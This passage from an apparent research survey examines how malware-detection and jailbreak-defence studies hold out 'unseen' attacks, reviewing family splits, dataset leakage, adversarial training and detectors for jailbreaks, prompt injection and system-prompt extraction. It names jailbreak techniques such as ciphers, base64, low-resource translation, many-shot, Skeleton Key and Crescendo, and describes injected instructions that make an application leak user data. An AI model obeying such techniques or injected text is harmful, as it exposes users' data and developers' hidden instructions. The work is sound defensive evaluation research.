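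The opposite error puts several lineages under one name. ClarAVy labelled 47 files as NukeSped that belonged to 33 other families, all attributed to North Korean groups. Holding out NukeSped would remove a few files from each of these families, while others could stay in training under their proper names. *DeepOrigin* (Cordonsky, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2018) reports 97.7% accuracy at telling new malware families from known ones. The new families were all ransomware, and one of the 14 known families was Blocker, which the paper describes as a generic name for ransomware, so relatives of the new families could have been in the training data.

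A new family name also doesn't guarantee that a detector will flag a file as new. Joyce and colleagues withheld 131 files that were each the only member of their family, mixed them with 297 files from known families, and tested whether three standard outlier detectors could find the new ones. One detector found none. The one that found the most caught 38.2% of them, but only 23.3% of the files it flagged were new. Files from new families made up 31% of the mixture, so flagging files at random would have been more precise.

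### Easy and hard splits with no shared family

In *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023) let researchers choose how the training and test families are related. Common detectors already score above 90% on a random split, so researchers need a very large test set to see whether a new detector is better. The team wanted a harder test, which would show differences with fewer files.

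Patel and colleagues used the 184 most common families in VirusShare, a public malware collection, with labels from AVClass. Each family had 8,000 files for training and 2,000 for testing. For each family, they trained a separate copy of MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, using only that family's training files and 8,000 harmless files. They then measured each copy's recall on all 184 families. The results form a 184 × 184 transfer matrix M, where M[t, v] is the recall on family v after training on family t. Training on some families was almost useless for detecting any other, and some families were easy to detect whatever the training family was.

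The next step was to search the matrix for a set T of ten training families and a set V of ten test families with

|M[t, v] − τ| ≤ ε for every t in T and every v in V

Here τ is the target recall, which they set to 0.9 for Easy splits, 0.5 for Medium and 0.25 for Hard. The tolerance ε starts at 0.05. The search runs as follows:

1. List all pairs (t, v) whose recall lies within ε of the target.
2. Draw a pair at random and discard it if either family is already in use.
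3. Compare t with every test family chosen so far, and v with every training family chosen so far. Discard the pair if any recall lies outside the tolerance.
4. Otherwise add t to the training families and v to the test families.
5. Stop at ten of each. If the search gets stuck, raise ε by 0.05 and continue.

Suppose a Medium search has already accepted family A for training and family B for testing. It then draws C for training and D for testing, and a model trained on C catches 48% of D. The search keeps the new pair only if a model trained on A also catches 45% to 55% of D, and one trained on C catches 45% to 55% of B. Without this check, a split could reach its target recall by averaging very easy families with nearly undetectable ones.

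Patel and colleagues built ten splits at each level and ran four detectors on them: MalConv, its successor MalConvGCT, a detector that looked for particular six-byte sequences, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and works on features that experts designed.

| Split | Six-byte sequences | MalConv | MalConvGCT | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.87% | 91.14% | 93.29% | 99.64% |
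| Easy | 79.48% | 85.88% | 83.43% | 99.08% |
| Medium | 66.06% | 63.81% | 61.51% | 90.80% |
| Hard | 58.52% | 44.73% | 33.49% | 72.80% |

The paper calls these figures accuracy, but those for the new splits may be recall. The paper's set-up implies that half of each test set is harmless, so a detector that flagged nothing would be 50% accurate, and it is hard to see how MalConvGCT could get 33.49%.

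No family name occurs on both sides of any of these splits, yet XGBoost's score ranges from 99.08% to 72.80%. A researcher who happened to draw an Easy split could truthfully report near-perfect detection of unseen families, while the same detector would seem to miss a large part of them on a Hard split. Keeping family names separate therefore does very little to establish how new or difficult a test is.

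The differences also seem to extend beyond MalConv. Patel and colleagues built the splits from MalConv's transfer matrix alone, yet the order of difficulty was the same for XGBoost, a much stronger model that uses different features. They describe XGBoost's own transfer matrix as nearly identical. So the relatedness is at least partly a property of the files.

Two families may resemble each other because they share code, because their authors used the same packer (a tool that compresses or encrypts a program to hide its contents), or because they are one lineage under two names. The Easy search looks for pairs in which training on one family catches about 90% of the other, and a lineage that AVClass had split in two would probably fit that description. Patel and colleagues do not test for this. AVClass may do better on these 184 common families than on the difficult files in MOTIF, but it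 probably still makes some of these errors.

Simpler ways of choosing families gave erratic results. When trained on the five families that transferred best on average, MalConv caught about 70% of malware across all 184 families, but recall varied greatly between families. As more such families were added, up to 35, average recall fluctuated between 71% and 81%. When trained on the ten families that transferred worst, MalConv caught nearly all malware from those ten and almost none from the rest.

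These scores don't estimate how well a detector will do on the next family to appear, because the search picked families for their difficulty. A random sample of families would give a better estimate. But any study that holds out families could report the same kind of matrix alongside its score, showing how well a detector trained on each training family alone detects each test family.

### Near-duplicates in Android datasets

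Two apps can also look identical to a detector without any help from their labels. Android malware detectors usually work on a list of ones and zeros that records which permissions an app requests, which system functions it calls and so on. Different apps can produce the same list. In Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024), *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, a test app counts as leakage in either of two cases:

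- Its feature list is identical to that of at least one training app.
- For a detector that reads an app's structure as a graph, the network's numerical summary of the app is almost identical to that of a training app. The threshold was a cosine similarity very close to 1, such as 0.9998.

Liu and colleagues first re-ran a 2023 study by Chen, Ding and Wagner, which retrained detectors every month on a limited number of newly labelled apps. By the first definition, about 10% to 40% of the test apps in one dataset were leakage, and about 10% to 30% in the other. Liu and colleagues then examined their own comparison of a graph neural network with a random forest on Google Play apps, where the leaked share under the two definitions combined was often more than half. Both studies had trained on older apps and tested on newer ones, but this did not keep duplicates out of the test sets.

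The table gives one example from each study. The measure is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of malicious apps a detector labels correctly and the share of harmless apps it labels correctly.

| Test | Detector | All test apps | Leaked apps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo data, 50 new labels a month | Chen and colleagues' method | 84.8% | 71.9% |
| AndroZoo data, 50 new labels a month | Best earlier method | 75.5% | 71.1% |
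| Google Play apps, first test period | Random forest | 92.1% | 63.6% |
| Google Play apps, first test period | Graph network | 90.4% | 78.8% |

In the AndroZoo example, the new method's lead shrank from 9.4 points to less than one. On Google Play apps, the random forest was ahead in all eight test periods on the full data, but the graph network was ahead in seven of them after the removal. In the first period, the share of malware that the random forest missed rose from 15.8% to 72.8%, because most of what it had detected before matched apps in its training data.

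Real users also install near-copies of known apps, so a score on the full data may be a fair estimate of what the detector will catch. Liu and colleagues acknowledge these copies but argue that a company can catch known malware more cheaply with a stored signature and needs machine learning only for the rest. They simulated this by looking up the duplicates and giving only the other apps to the model. The graph network then beat the random forest on the complete test data as well. This is a good argument for removing duplicates when choosing between detectors, and any claim about unseen malware clearly needs the score without duplicates. An operator with no signature system might still care more about the score on the full data.

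The check is also worth running on family-disjoint splits. It doesn't use family names, so it would find copies of one program that had ended up on both sides of the split under different names.

### Two separately collected corpora

Researchers can also hold out all the files from one source. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017), which introduced MalConv, used two corpora that different people had collected in different ways. The harmless files in Group A came from a clean installation of Windows and some common applications, and the malicious ones came from VirusShare. Group B came from an antivirus company and was meant to resemble the files on real machines.

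Earlier work had found that detectors trained on Group A did badly on Group B because they had learned to recognise files from Microsoft rather than benign files. Raff and colleagues therefore trained only on Group B and tested on both. Their test on Group A is an early example of holding out a data source, though only from Group B to Group A. The table shows balanced accuracy for MalConv and a detector that uses short byte sequences.

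| Detector | Training files | Group B (same source) | Group A (other source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 400,000 | 89.6% | 88.1% |
| Byte sequences | 400,000 | 92.5% | 87.0% |
| MalConv | 2 million | 90.9% | 94.0% |
| Byte sequences | 2 million | 91.6% | 82.6% |

With five times as much training data, MalConv gained 5.9 points on Group A, while the byte-sequence detector lost 4.4, apparently because it had become more closely fitted to the company's collection. If tested only on Group B, which came from the other source, the byte-sequence detector would look better at both training-set sizes.

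A split by source does not control for lineage, since the same malware family may occur in both corpora. A split by family doesn't control for source either. In the splits of Patel and colleagues, all malicious files come from VirusShare and all harmless ones from another collection called EMBER. A detector could gain something by telling the two collections apart, even with no family in common between training and test. (Prompt datasets have a similar problem.)

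### Training on one disguise and testing on another

The relevant test for claims about evasion is to train a detector on one kind of alteration and attack it with another. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) did this in three fields in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. Their malware attack, AIMED, edits the program file and runs the result in an isolated test environment to check that it still works, which takes about 45 seconds per example. PGD takes 0.002 seconds because it changes only the numbers that the detector receives, but the result may not correspond to any program that could exist. Developers would save a lot of work if training on PGD examples protected detectors against realistic ones.

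The table shows the share of altered examples that each model classified correctly.

| Field and test attack | No adversarial examples in training | Trained on a different attack | Trained on the test attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% (PGD) | 95.24% |
| Botnet traffic, FENCE | 0% | 100% (PGD) | 100% |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% (DeepWordBug) | 43.21% |

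FENCE alters records of network traffic while keeping them consistent, for example by adjusting the number of bytes when it changes the number of packets. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, and DeepWordBug misspells them. The botnet row shows one of three datasets, and training on PGD also gave 100% on the other two.

Training on one attack did almost nothing for malware, gave full protection for botnet traffic and helped somewhat for text. Using four times as many PGD examples did not help the malware detector. In the text experiment, protection carried over well between two attacks that swap synonyms, and much less from misspellings to synonyms. Training on TextFooler, which swaps synonyms, raised accuracy against PWWS, which does the same, from 18.45% to 44.95%. Training on DeepWordBug, which misspells words, raised it to only 28.01%.

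Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the pattern by the direction and size of the changes each attack makes. They used cosine similarity to compare the attacks' changes to the same example. A similarity of 1 means the changes are in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The similarity between PGD and AIMED was 0.39, and AIMED's changes were far larger. For botnet traffic, the similarity was 0.88 to 0.97, and on the dataset they examined, both attacks mainly changed the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port.

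This is plausible, but it rests on only three fields, and the text results fit it less well. The similarity for tweets was 0.92, higher than on two of the three botnet datasets, yet the protection was only partial. The malware result may have another cause. The detector was a random forest, which has no gradients for PGD to follow, so the researchers ran PGD on a separate neural network and reused the examples. Two other attacks on the features, which use genetic algorithms instead of gradients, helped no more in training, so the use of a separate network is probably not the whole explanation.

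Li and colleagues tested both directions on their Windows detector, which turns each file into an image before classifying it. PGD slightly changes every pixel of that image. MalGuise edits the program, rerouting some of its function calls through new code padded with instructions that do nothing. The table gives attack success rates for one defence of each type, averaged over five test months and three thresholds.

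| Training | PGD, limit 2/255 | PGD, limit 8/255 | MalGuise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 100% | 100% | 12.9% |
| PGD, limit 2/255 | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% |
| MalGuise | 100% | 100% | 5.1% |

Training on MalGuise gave no protection against PGD. The evidence on whether training on PGD protects against MalGuise is weaker, because MalGuise succeeded only 12.9% of the time against the undefended detector, which left little room for improvement. Training on PGD with a limit of 8/255 reduced that rate to 10.2%, a difference well within the variation between months. The two attacks also differ in their access to the detector, as well as in the kind of change they make. PGD uses the detector's internal weights, while MalGuise uses only its scores, so the experiment doesn't show which difference matters most.

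Other studies mostly agree that adversarial training protects best against attacks similar to those used in training. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) trained a detector on each of several attacks and tested it on all of them. Every detector resisted the attack it was trained on, but all except one handled at least one other attack poorly. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) found that adversarial training helped against every attack within the threat model, but most against those used in training. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) found, like Dyrmishi and colleagues, that training on gradient attacks did little against an attacker who changes the program itself. Lucas and colleagues (2023, 2024) had more success defending against attacks that add bytes, substitute equivalent instructions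 or move blocks of code. According to Li and colleagues, adversarial training can protect detectors effectively against all three.

Some studies never test a detector on attacks that weren't used to train it. Rullo points out that EXE-scanner, a detector trained only on disguised malware, was tested with the same attacks that produced its training data. Such a test can't show whether the detector would recognise a new disguise, however many lineages the test includes.

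## How do jailbreak and prompt-injection studies choose their held-out attacks?

A malware study can hold out families of programs or the methods used to disguise them. Studies of attacks on language models have a similar choice, because a jailbreak prompt combines a harmful request with a technique for getting the model to answer it. Most published tests keep only one of these out of training, often the request.

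### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt extraction

The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, while in a prompt injection it is usually a third party who plants instructions in a web page or an email. An application built on a language model reads the text and follows the instructions, for example by sending the user's private data to the attacker. Prompt extraction aims to recover the system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions to the model.

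Researchers draw the line between jailbreaking and prompt injection differently. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* treats them as separate aims, but one of its four extraction tools, PromptFuzz, is a program for testing prompt injection.

Separating the request from the technique is harder for prompt injection because the request is often harmless in itself. "Forward this email" is an ordinary instruction when it comes from the user but an attack when it comes from a stranger's web page. A detector therefore needs information about an instruction's source as well as its content.

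### Holding out requests, techniques or both

Suppose someone tries to jailbreak a model by asking for a phishing email in the form of a film script. A detector might flag the prompt because it recognises the request for a phishing email or because it recognises the film-script format. A test using this prompt can support different conclusions depending on which of the two also occurred in training.

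| | Technique also in training | Technique new |
|---|---|---|
| Request also in training | The detector may recognise either part | The detector may recognise the request |
| Request new | The detector may recognise the technique | The detector can rely on neither |

Some detectors rely on the jailbreak technique to decide what to flag. In *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), researchers at CeSIA, a French AI-safety organisation, varied harmfulness and technique separately, using 990 plain prompts, a third of them harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. Some detectors on the market flagged everything inside a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, but often missed harmful questions asked directly. One product, LLM Guard, did well against the rewriting attack PAIR but caught none of the requests written in base64 or hexadecimal, two simple text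 encodings. Some of these products are only meant to find jailbreaks, which may partly explain why they miss plain harmful questions, but failing to catch a simple encoding is harder to excuse.

### New requests with familiar techniques

The simplest design splits a dataset by row, with one prompt per row. In *NeuroArmor*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) split a pool of jailbreak prompts this way, with 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Their defence compares a model's internal activations on a prompt with those on three safe rewrites that keep the same topic, such as a question about the risks. If the activations differ too much, the defence steers the model towards a refusal or a harmless answer.

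Lin and colleagues tested a defence on Llama-3-8B with 2,416 held-out jailbreaks. The share that got past the model's refusals fell from 41.56% to 1.57%. Not every answer that gets through is harmful, so they also had GPT-4 judge the answers, and the harmful share fell from 25.66% to 0.87%. The defence works very well on this test, but the test's nine techniques, which include GCG, base64 and translation into Zulu, come from the same pool as the training prompts.

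It is less clear how well the split separated the requests. Lin and colleagues removed duplicates from the 8,456 training prompts and were left with 1,725 distinct entries, so many requests probably recurred under several techniques. They report that no row and no exact request occurred on both sides of the split, but also that 18% of held-out prompts exactly matched an entry stored from training. Those results are hard to reconcile. They also do not claim to have removed requests that differ only in wording.

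Their best evidence on other techniques comes from SafeMTData, a separate set of 600 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The defence reduced attack success on these from 83.67% to 13.83%, a large improvement, but the remaining rate is almost nine times as high as on the main test. Even these attacks were not entirely new to the defence, because its developers had written rules to detect multi-turn escalation. Its keyword list also includes "base64", so a technique absent from the training data may still have been familiar to the developers.

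Luo and Han also tested new requests with familiar techniques, though they started from a much wider set of attacks. They wanted to find the best combinations of existing defences, and sorted 19 attacks into five groups by similarity:

- strings found with the help of another model's gradients
- instructions about the style of the answer
- personas that the model should adopt
- requests disguised as another task or put into another form
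- prompts that another language model writes

The researchers dropped the persona attacks, which did worse than plain harmful requests on two of the more advanced models, and chose five representative attacks from the other four groups. They used these five attacks both to select defences and to measure the final combinations. The most secure combination reduced attack success by 97.4% on average.

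Luo and Han then tested their three recommended combinations on two newer models with 200 requests from another benchmark, only 13.5% of which overlapped with the earlier ones. The most secure combination reduced attack success by 100% on one model and 96.3% on the other. This is good evidence for Luo and Han's claim that the result holds for new models and new requests. However, they used the same five attacks that they had used in choosing the combinations, so the test provides no evidence about new techniques.

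The 14 unused attacks could have provided such evidence. Eleven belonged to groups that had a representative, and three were personas. Luo and Han point out that testing every attack against every defence would cost too much, but they would only have had to run the three final combinations. (The guard models in those combinations come from other developers, who may have trained them on some of these attacks.)

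The results on undefended models also give reason to doubt that five attacks can represent 19. SequentialBreak, which hides a request in a series of tasks, and MultiJail, which translates it, are in the same group, but on GPT-4o SequentialBreak succeeded for 98% of requests and MultiJail for none. Leaving out the personas is questionable too, because one persona succeeded for 99% of requests on Vicuna and 64% on GPT-3.5, the two models on which Luo and Han compared the defences.

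### Altered variants of known strategies

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) assumes that new jailbreaks will sometimes succeed and studies how quickly a developer can block them afterwards. Its benchmark, RapidResponseBench, contains six attack strategies. In the main experiment, the developer sees one successful example of each. A language model then writes up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, and the developer uses them to fine-tune a filter that reads incoming prompts.

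The filter reduced attack success by 99.6% on new requests that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% on altered variants of the strategies. Each test set used 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. No request was assigned to more than one set, but Luo and Han mention that AdvBench contains duplicates, so a few may still have appeared in more than one. Peng and colleagues call the variants out-of-distribution, but some are much newer than others.

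| Strategy | Version the defender saw | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Many-shot | Many examples of a model complying | More examples |
| Cipher | Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | Morse code |
| ReNeLLM | Request inside a table or program | Request inside a paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also asks it to begin by agreeing |
| PAIR | Another model rewrites the prompt | Also has translated words, misspellings and random characters |
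| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several turns | Also encodes each message |

The many-shot variant is a known method at a new setting, and Morse code is a new method in a known family. The PAIR and Crescendo variants are closer to composite attacks. The PAIR variant adds changes that ReNeLLM already makes in training, and encoding a Crescendo message is much like using a cipher. The filter was therefore trained on something like each part, but not on the combination.

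The variants still make a useful test. Another defence in the study had a language model write text patterns that match the observed attacks. Like the fine-tuned filter, it did very well on the original strategies after one example of each, but its performance fell much more on the variants. Testing only the original strategies would have made the two defences look more alike. The benchmark could also test a claim about new families if the defender saw examples of five strategies and was then tested on the sixth. Peng and colleagues do not make that claim, since their method depends on seeing an example first.

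### Training on requests without any technique

In the main test of the chat-model defence AttentionSwitch, most of the "unseen" attacks were close relatives of GCG, which was used in training. In a stricter test, Obidov and colleagues trained the defence on 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless prompts, none of which used a jailbreak technique. It rejected 96.44% of harmful prompts across nine attack types and five models, compared with 96.58% after training on plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG. The undefended models rejected about 71%.

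The table shows average rejection rates over the five models. In the adaptive versions, the attack searches for prompts that work against the defended model itself.

| Test attack | No defence | Trained on plain requests only |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks | 57.2% | 94.4% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 95.6% |
| PAIR | 48.9% | 93.8% |
| GCG, adaptive | 69.5% | 88.9% |
| PAIR, adaptive | 48.9% | 81.5% |

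This is much stronger evidence than the main test, because training included no techniques related to the ones tested. It also suggests that the defence does not work by learning techniques. The undefended models already refuse most plain harmful requests, and training probably strengthens that refusal enough that the models still refuse when the attack text is added.

Whether a technique was in training mattered little. After training on all three types, the defence rejected human-written jailbreaks, one of the three, least often on four of the five models. On two of those four, it rejected more of them after training on plain requests alone (93.19% compared with 72.77% on DeepSeek, and 85.11% compared with 74.04% on OpenChat). On the other two, it rejected slightly fewer. With only five training examples of each type, some of this may be chance.

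Most of the nine attack types add text around a request without hiding it, and PAIR rewrites the request in ordinary language. None uses a cipher or a translation, although Obidov and colleagues mention both as known attacks. The result therefore supports a claim about new families of technique that leave the request readable, but it doesn't show what happens when the model has to decode the request first.

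### Leaving out one tool at a time

AdvGuard, the detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, is the only one of the five defences with a leave-one-family-out test. Each "family" is the output of one extraction tool. Zhang and colleagues' attack paraphrases its questions repeatedly, PLeak optimises its queries on a substitute model, LeakAgent trains an attacking agent by reinforcement learning, and PromptFuzz mutates existing prompts. Mean recall on the omitted tool's output was 99.98%, with no false positives.

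These tools work in very different ways, but AdvGuard's final classifier never sees the words they produce:

1. A separate detector checks each query on its own and can block it at once.
2. If the query passes, AdvGuard links it to the most similar earlier query in the session, provided that the similarity exceeds a threshold.
3. When a group of linked queries reaches 30, a statistical test checks whether its total similarity is unusually high.
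4. If it is, a neural network classifies the group from the strength and arrangement of its links.

The pattern left by repeated attempts is therefore what carries over from training to test. All four tools send many similar queries, and the study built all their graphs in the same way.

The leave-one-out test is also easier in one respect than the study's other tests, because its test cases were complete graphs. Each round had about 2,000 of them, half of which were attacks. In another test, the researchers mixed attack queries into streams of harmless ones, and recall ranged from 91.14% to 100% even though they had not excluded any tool from training.

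### The five designs compared

| Study | Kept out of training | Still shared with training | Reading of "unseen" that the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroArmor | Individual prompts | All nine techniques, possibly some requests | New instances of a known method |
| CASCADE | Most requests and two target models, in the final test | All five attacks, also used to select the defences | New instances of a known method |
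| RapidResponseBench | Requests and altered variants | All six basic strategies | New settings and new methods in known families |
| AttentionSwitch, plain requests only | Every jailbreak technique | Requests that remain readable | A new family, if it leaves the request readable |
| AdvGuard | One extraction tool at a time | Many similar queries, the same way of building graphs | A new method in a known family |

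NeuroArmor and CASCADE did not train the target model on attack examples, so "training" here includes the data researchers used to build or select the defence.

The table groups the four tools in AdvGuard's entry by the information available to the detector, but this choice is open to dispute. Someone who defines a family by how an attack finds its queries would count each tool as a separate family, and the result would support the most demanding reading.

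### Two explanations for a near-perfect score

AdvGuard's 99.98% could mean that it has learned to recognise prompt extraction in general, or that the four tools' attacks are so similar that training on three is enough to detect the fourth.

There is a good case that AdvGuard generalizes. The four tools' queries differ enough in their text that PromptGuard, a public text-based detector that the study used for comparison, caught about 95% of those from the paraphrasing attack but only about 35% of those from LeakAgent. AdvGuard detected a feature that these attacks share and PromptGuard missed. When PLeak and LeakAgent ran live against AdvGuard, they recovered the exact hidden prompt at most 1% of the time, compared with 73% to 95% without a defence. But the researchers ran both tools with their standard settings, so neither was set up to make its queries less similar.

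There is also strong evidence that the detector relies mainly on repetition. With only the check on individual queries, AdvGuard caught 69% of attacks hidden among ordinary conversations. Adding the statistical test, which uses no examples of attacks, raised this to 100% without the trained graph classifier. If the detector can find nearly every attack without having seen any of the tools, its success after seeing three of them is not surprising.

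Both explanations are probably right in part. AdvGuard does seem to generalize across tools, but only to extraction attempts that repeat themselves. A transfer matrix would not settle the matter, because both explanations predict that a detector trained on any one tool would catch the other three. The useful test varies repetition and intent separately:

| | Many similar queries | Few or dissimilar queries |
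|---|---|---|
| Prompt extraction | The existing leave-one-out test | A new attack test |
| Harmless use | A matched harmless control | Ordinary traffic |

For the new attack test, researchers could use extraction methods that succeed within a few queries or that change the subject between attempts, both of which the paper acknowledges are possible. The graph stage cannot help until 30 linked queries have accumulated, so the result would depend on the check of individual queries. That check caught 95% to 99.67% of the attack prompts in five other collections, so recall might stay high, but the 69% among conversations shows that it could also drop sharply.

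The matched harmless control would be long sessions in which someone keeps revising one letter or piece of code, which the paper names as a source of large groups of similar queries. AdvGuard wrongly flagged 1.34% to 3.42% of harmless queries when the researchers mixed attacks into everyday conversations, but most everyday conversations are less repetitive than these revision sessions. If AdvGuard kept its false positive rate low on the revision sessions and its recall high on the less repetitive attacks, it would have learned much more than repetition. If it failed on both, the four tools would count as one family for this detector.

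AttentionSwitch needs a different pair of tests. After training on human-written jailbreaks alone, it rejected every test prompt on two models, so the existing attacks can't reveal a weakness on those models. One test would put the harmful requests into ciphers or less common languages that the model can still understand. The other would attach the same jailbreak techniques to harmless requests. Obidov and colleagues used harmless prompts with alarming wording, but these contain no jailbreak technique. The defence refused few of them (10.32% after training on plain requests), but that doesn't show whether it would also refuse a harmless question followed by a string of odd characters.

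## What makes two attacks different?

Whether AdvGuard's four test tools count as one family or four depends on how a researcher compares them. There are at least five ways to compare two attacks:

- the procedure that the attacker follows
- the set of inputs that the attack can reach
- how easily a classifier can tell the two attacks' outputs apart
- the mechanism inside the model that lets each attack succeed
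- whether a defence trained on one attack also helps against the other

They often give different answers for the same pair of attacks.

### The attacker's procedure

Most taxonomies group attacks by procedure, because this requires no experiments. A researcher can read a description of each attack to learn how it searches, what it tries to maximise and what access to the model it needs. GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN (which mutates prompts with a genetic algorithm) all differ by this criterion.

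Different procedures can have much the same effect. Ibrahim and colleagues attacked an image classifier with L∞ PGD, which increases the loss, and with DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point where the predicted label changes. Both attacks had a perturbation limit of 8/255. The classifier had trained only on PGD, but its accuracy was 47.3% against PGD and 46.3% against DeepFool.

Similar procedures can also have different effects. L2 PGD and the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner both follow gradients, but of different loss functions. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained a network against L2 PGD, its accuracy against that attack could improve while its accuracy against Carlini-Wagner fell. An algorithm's name also doesn't specify its settings. An L2-trained network for handwritten digits kept 85.9% accuracy against DeepFool with a limit of 0.11, but 0% with a limit of 0.4 and more steps.

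### The inputs an attack can reach

Dai and colleagues compare attacks by what the attacker is allowed to do. A threat model N assigns to each input x a set N(x) of inputs, including x itself, that the attacker may put in its place. If S is the threat model used in training and T is the one used at test time, an adversary is unforeseen when T(x) contains all of S(x) and more. It is *foreseen* when T(x) lies within S(x) for almost every input.

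The loss that matters is the average of the worst loss the attacker can cause:

L_N(f) = E[ max ℓ(f(x′), y) ], with x′ ranging over N(x)

For a foreseen adversary, L_T can't exceed L_S, because T is a subset of S. A developer who has achieved a low loss on S, on new data as well as on the training examples, needs no further test against T. For an unforeseen adversary, a low loss on S doesn't guarantee a low loss on T.

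We can use the definition to identify which attacks a defence has already covered, but not to judge how hard an unforeseen attack is. Dai and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on L∞ changes of up to 8/255, then tested it against two unforeseen adversaries that could combine those changes with either recolouring or warping the image. The network's accuracy was 47.47% against the training attack and stayed the same when recolouring was added, but fell to 4.38% when warping was added instead.

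Many pairs of attacks, such as the L1 and L∞ balls from the image studies, also fall outside the definition because neither set contains the other. Dai and colleagues handle this by testing on the union of the training attack and the new one. A set describes what an attacker may do, but two searches within the same set can find different things, which is why the Boundary Attack did far more damage than PGD on MNIST within the same L2 limit.

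This criterion is harder to apply to jailbreaks. Someone typing into a chat window can usually enter any text, so by this standard a cipher and a role-play have the same set of possible inputs. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to define a narrower set for each, such as all encodings of a given request for the cipher.

### A bound for unforeseen attacks

Dai and colleagues also asked how much worse the loss can get when T is larger than S. They split the network f into a part h that turns an input into a list of features and a part g that turns the features into class scores. The *variation* of h is the distance by which an attacker can move the features, averaged over inputs:

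V(h, T) = E[ max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ], with x₁ and x₂ ranging over T(x)

Their bound is

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

where σ limits how fast the class scores can change with the features, and ρ how fast the loss can change with the scores. The reasoning is short. Take the most damaging input in T(x) and the most damaging one in S(x). Both lie in T(x), so their features differ by no more than the largest distance within that set. Multiplying by σ limits the difference in scores, and multiplying by ρ limits the difference in loss. If ρ is 1, σ is 2 and the variation is 0.3, the larger threat model can raise the average worst loss by at most 0.6.

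The difficulty is that a developer can't compute V(h, T) without knowing T. The bound therefore becomes useful in training only if low variation on S implies low variation on T. Dai and colleagues express this with an *expansion function* s, which must satisfy

V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

for every h that the chosen type of network can represent. The function must also increase with its input, never fall below it, and approach zero as the input does. If it exists, s(V(h, S)) can replace V(h, T) in the bound, and the developer can lower the bound by reducing variation on the training attack alone.

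Sometimes no expansion function exists. If training includes no attacks, S(x) contains only x, so the variation on S is zero for every network, while the variation on T can be anything. For linear feature extractors, Dai and colleagues proved that a linear expansion function exists from one L_p ball to its union with another, provided there is a limit on how much more the extractor stretches some directions than others. They have no such proof for neural networks, but they measured 315 saved versions of an image network for each of two training norms. In all four pairings of L∞ and L2 threat models they tested, a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the results. This is encouraging for norms, but it doesn't extend to warps or fog.

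For the L∞-trained network, adding the variation to the training loss raised accuracy from 2.48% to 12.59% against an attacker who could choose among all the tested attacks. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 82.83% to 72.91%. Dai and colleagues warn that the bound can be quite loose and may predict the actual loss poorly, so it is better as a guide to training than as an estimate of robustness.

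### Telling the outputs apart

Another approach ignores how the attacks work and compares what they produce. Ibrahim and colleagues did this with their attack-guessing classifier, which named the right one of nine attacks and tunings on CIFAR-10 45.1% of the time, against 11% by chance. They built it in four steps:

1. They attacked photographs of airplanes, using a network already trained against L∞ PGD.
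2. They subtracted each original photograph from its altered version, which left only the perturbation.
3. They rescaled each perturbation separately.
4. They took an image classifier trained on ordinary photographs and retrained its last layer to name the attack.

With only five types of attack to choose from, a second version was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

This is good evidence that the attacks produce different perturbations, but it doesn't show that the difference matters to a defence. The classifier received only the perturbation. A defended network receives a photograph with the perturbation added, and it only has to classify whether the photograph shows an airplane. It can do that without identifying the attack, and the traces that identify an attack may have no effect on the classification.

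The nine-way classifier often mistook DeepFool for PGD when both were run at 8/255. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore trained another classifier on just these two attacks, and it was right about 63% of the time, so the attacks are distinguishable. But the network trained on PGD resisted DeepFool almost as well as it resisted PGD, so the difference between the attacks had little effect on that defence.

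With text, there can be a much wider gap between how easily two attacks can be told apart and how differently a detector treats them. For example, a simple language identifier would separate Zulu prompts from Scots Gaelic ones almost perfectly, even if a detector treated both as "not English".

If two attacks produced identical distributions, a defence would do about equally well against both, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. But a classifier's failure to separate two attacks is weak evidence that they are identical. The smaller network that the researchers tried first had great difficulty learning the task, even after 150 passes through the data. The cause of failure can also be trivial, as with their normal Carlini-Wagner attack, which was hard to recognise because the software sometimes stopped early and left the photograph almost unchanged.

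### The mechanism inside the model

Researchers have also tried to group language model jailbreaks by how they change the model's activations. Their conclusions seem to conflict. One study found that different jailbreaks rely on distinct mechanisms, while two others found a shared mechanism.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) found distinct mechanisms in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and report 10,800 attempts (the total may include the 300 plain requests). A grading model judged whether each answer was harmful. They then trained probes on the attacked model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, to predict whether the attempt would succeed.

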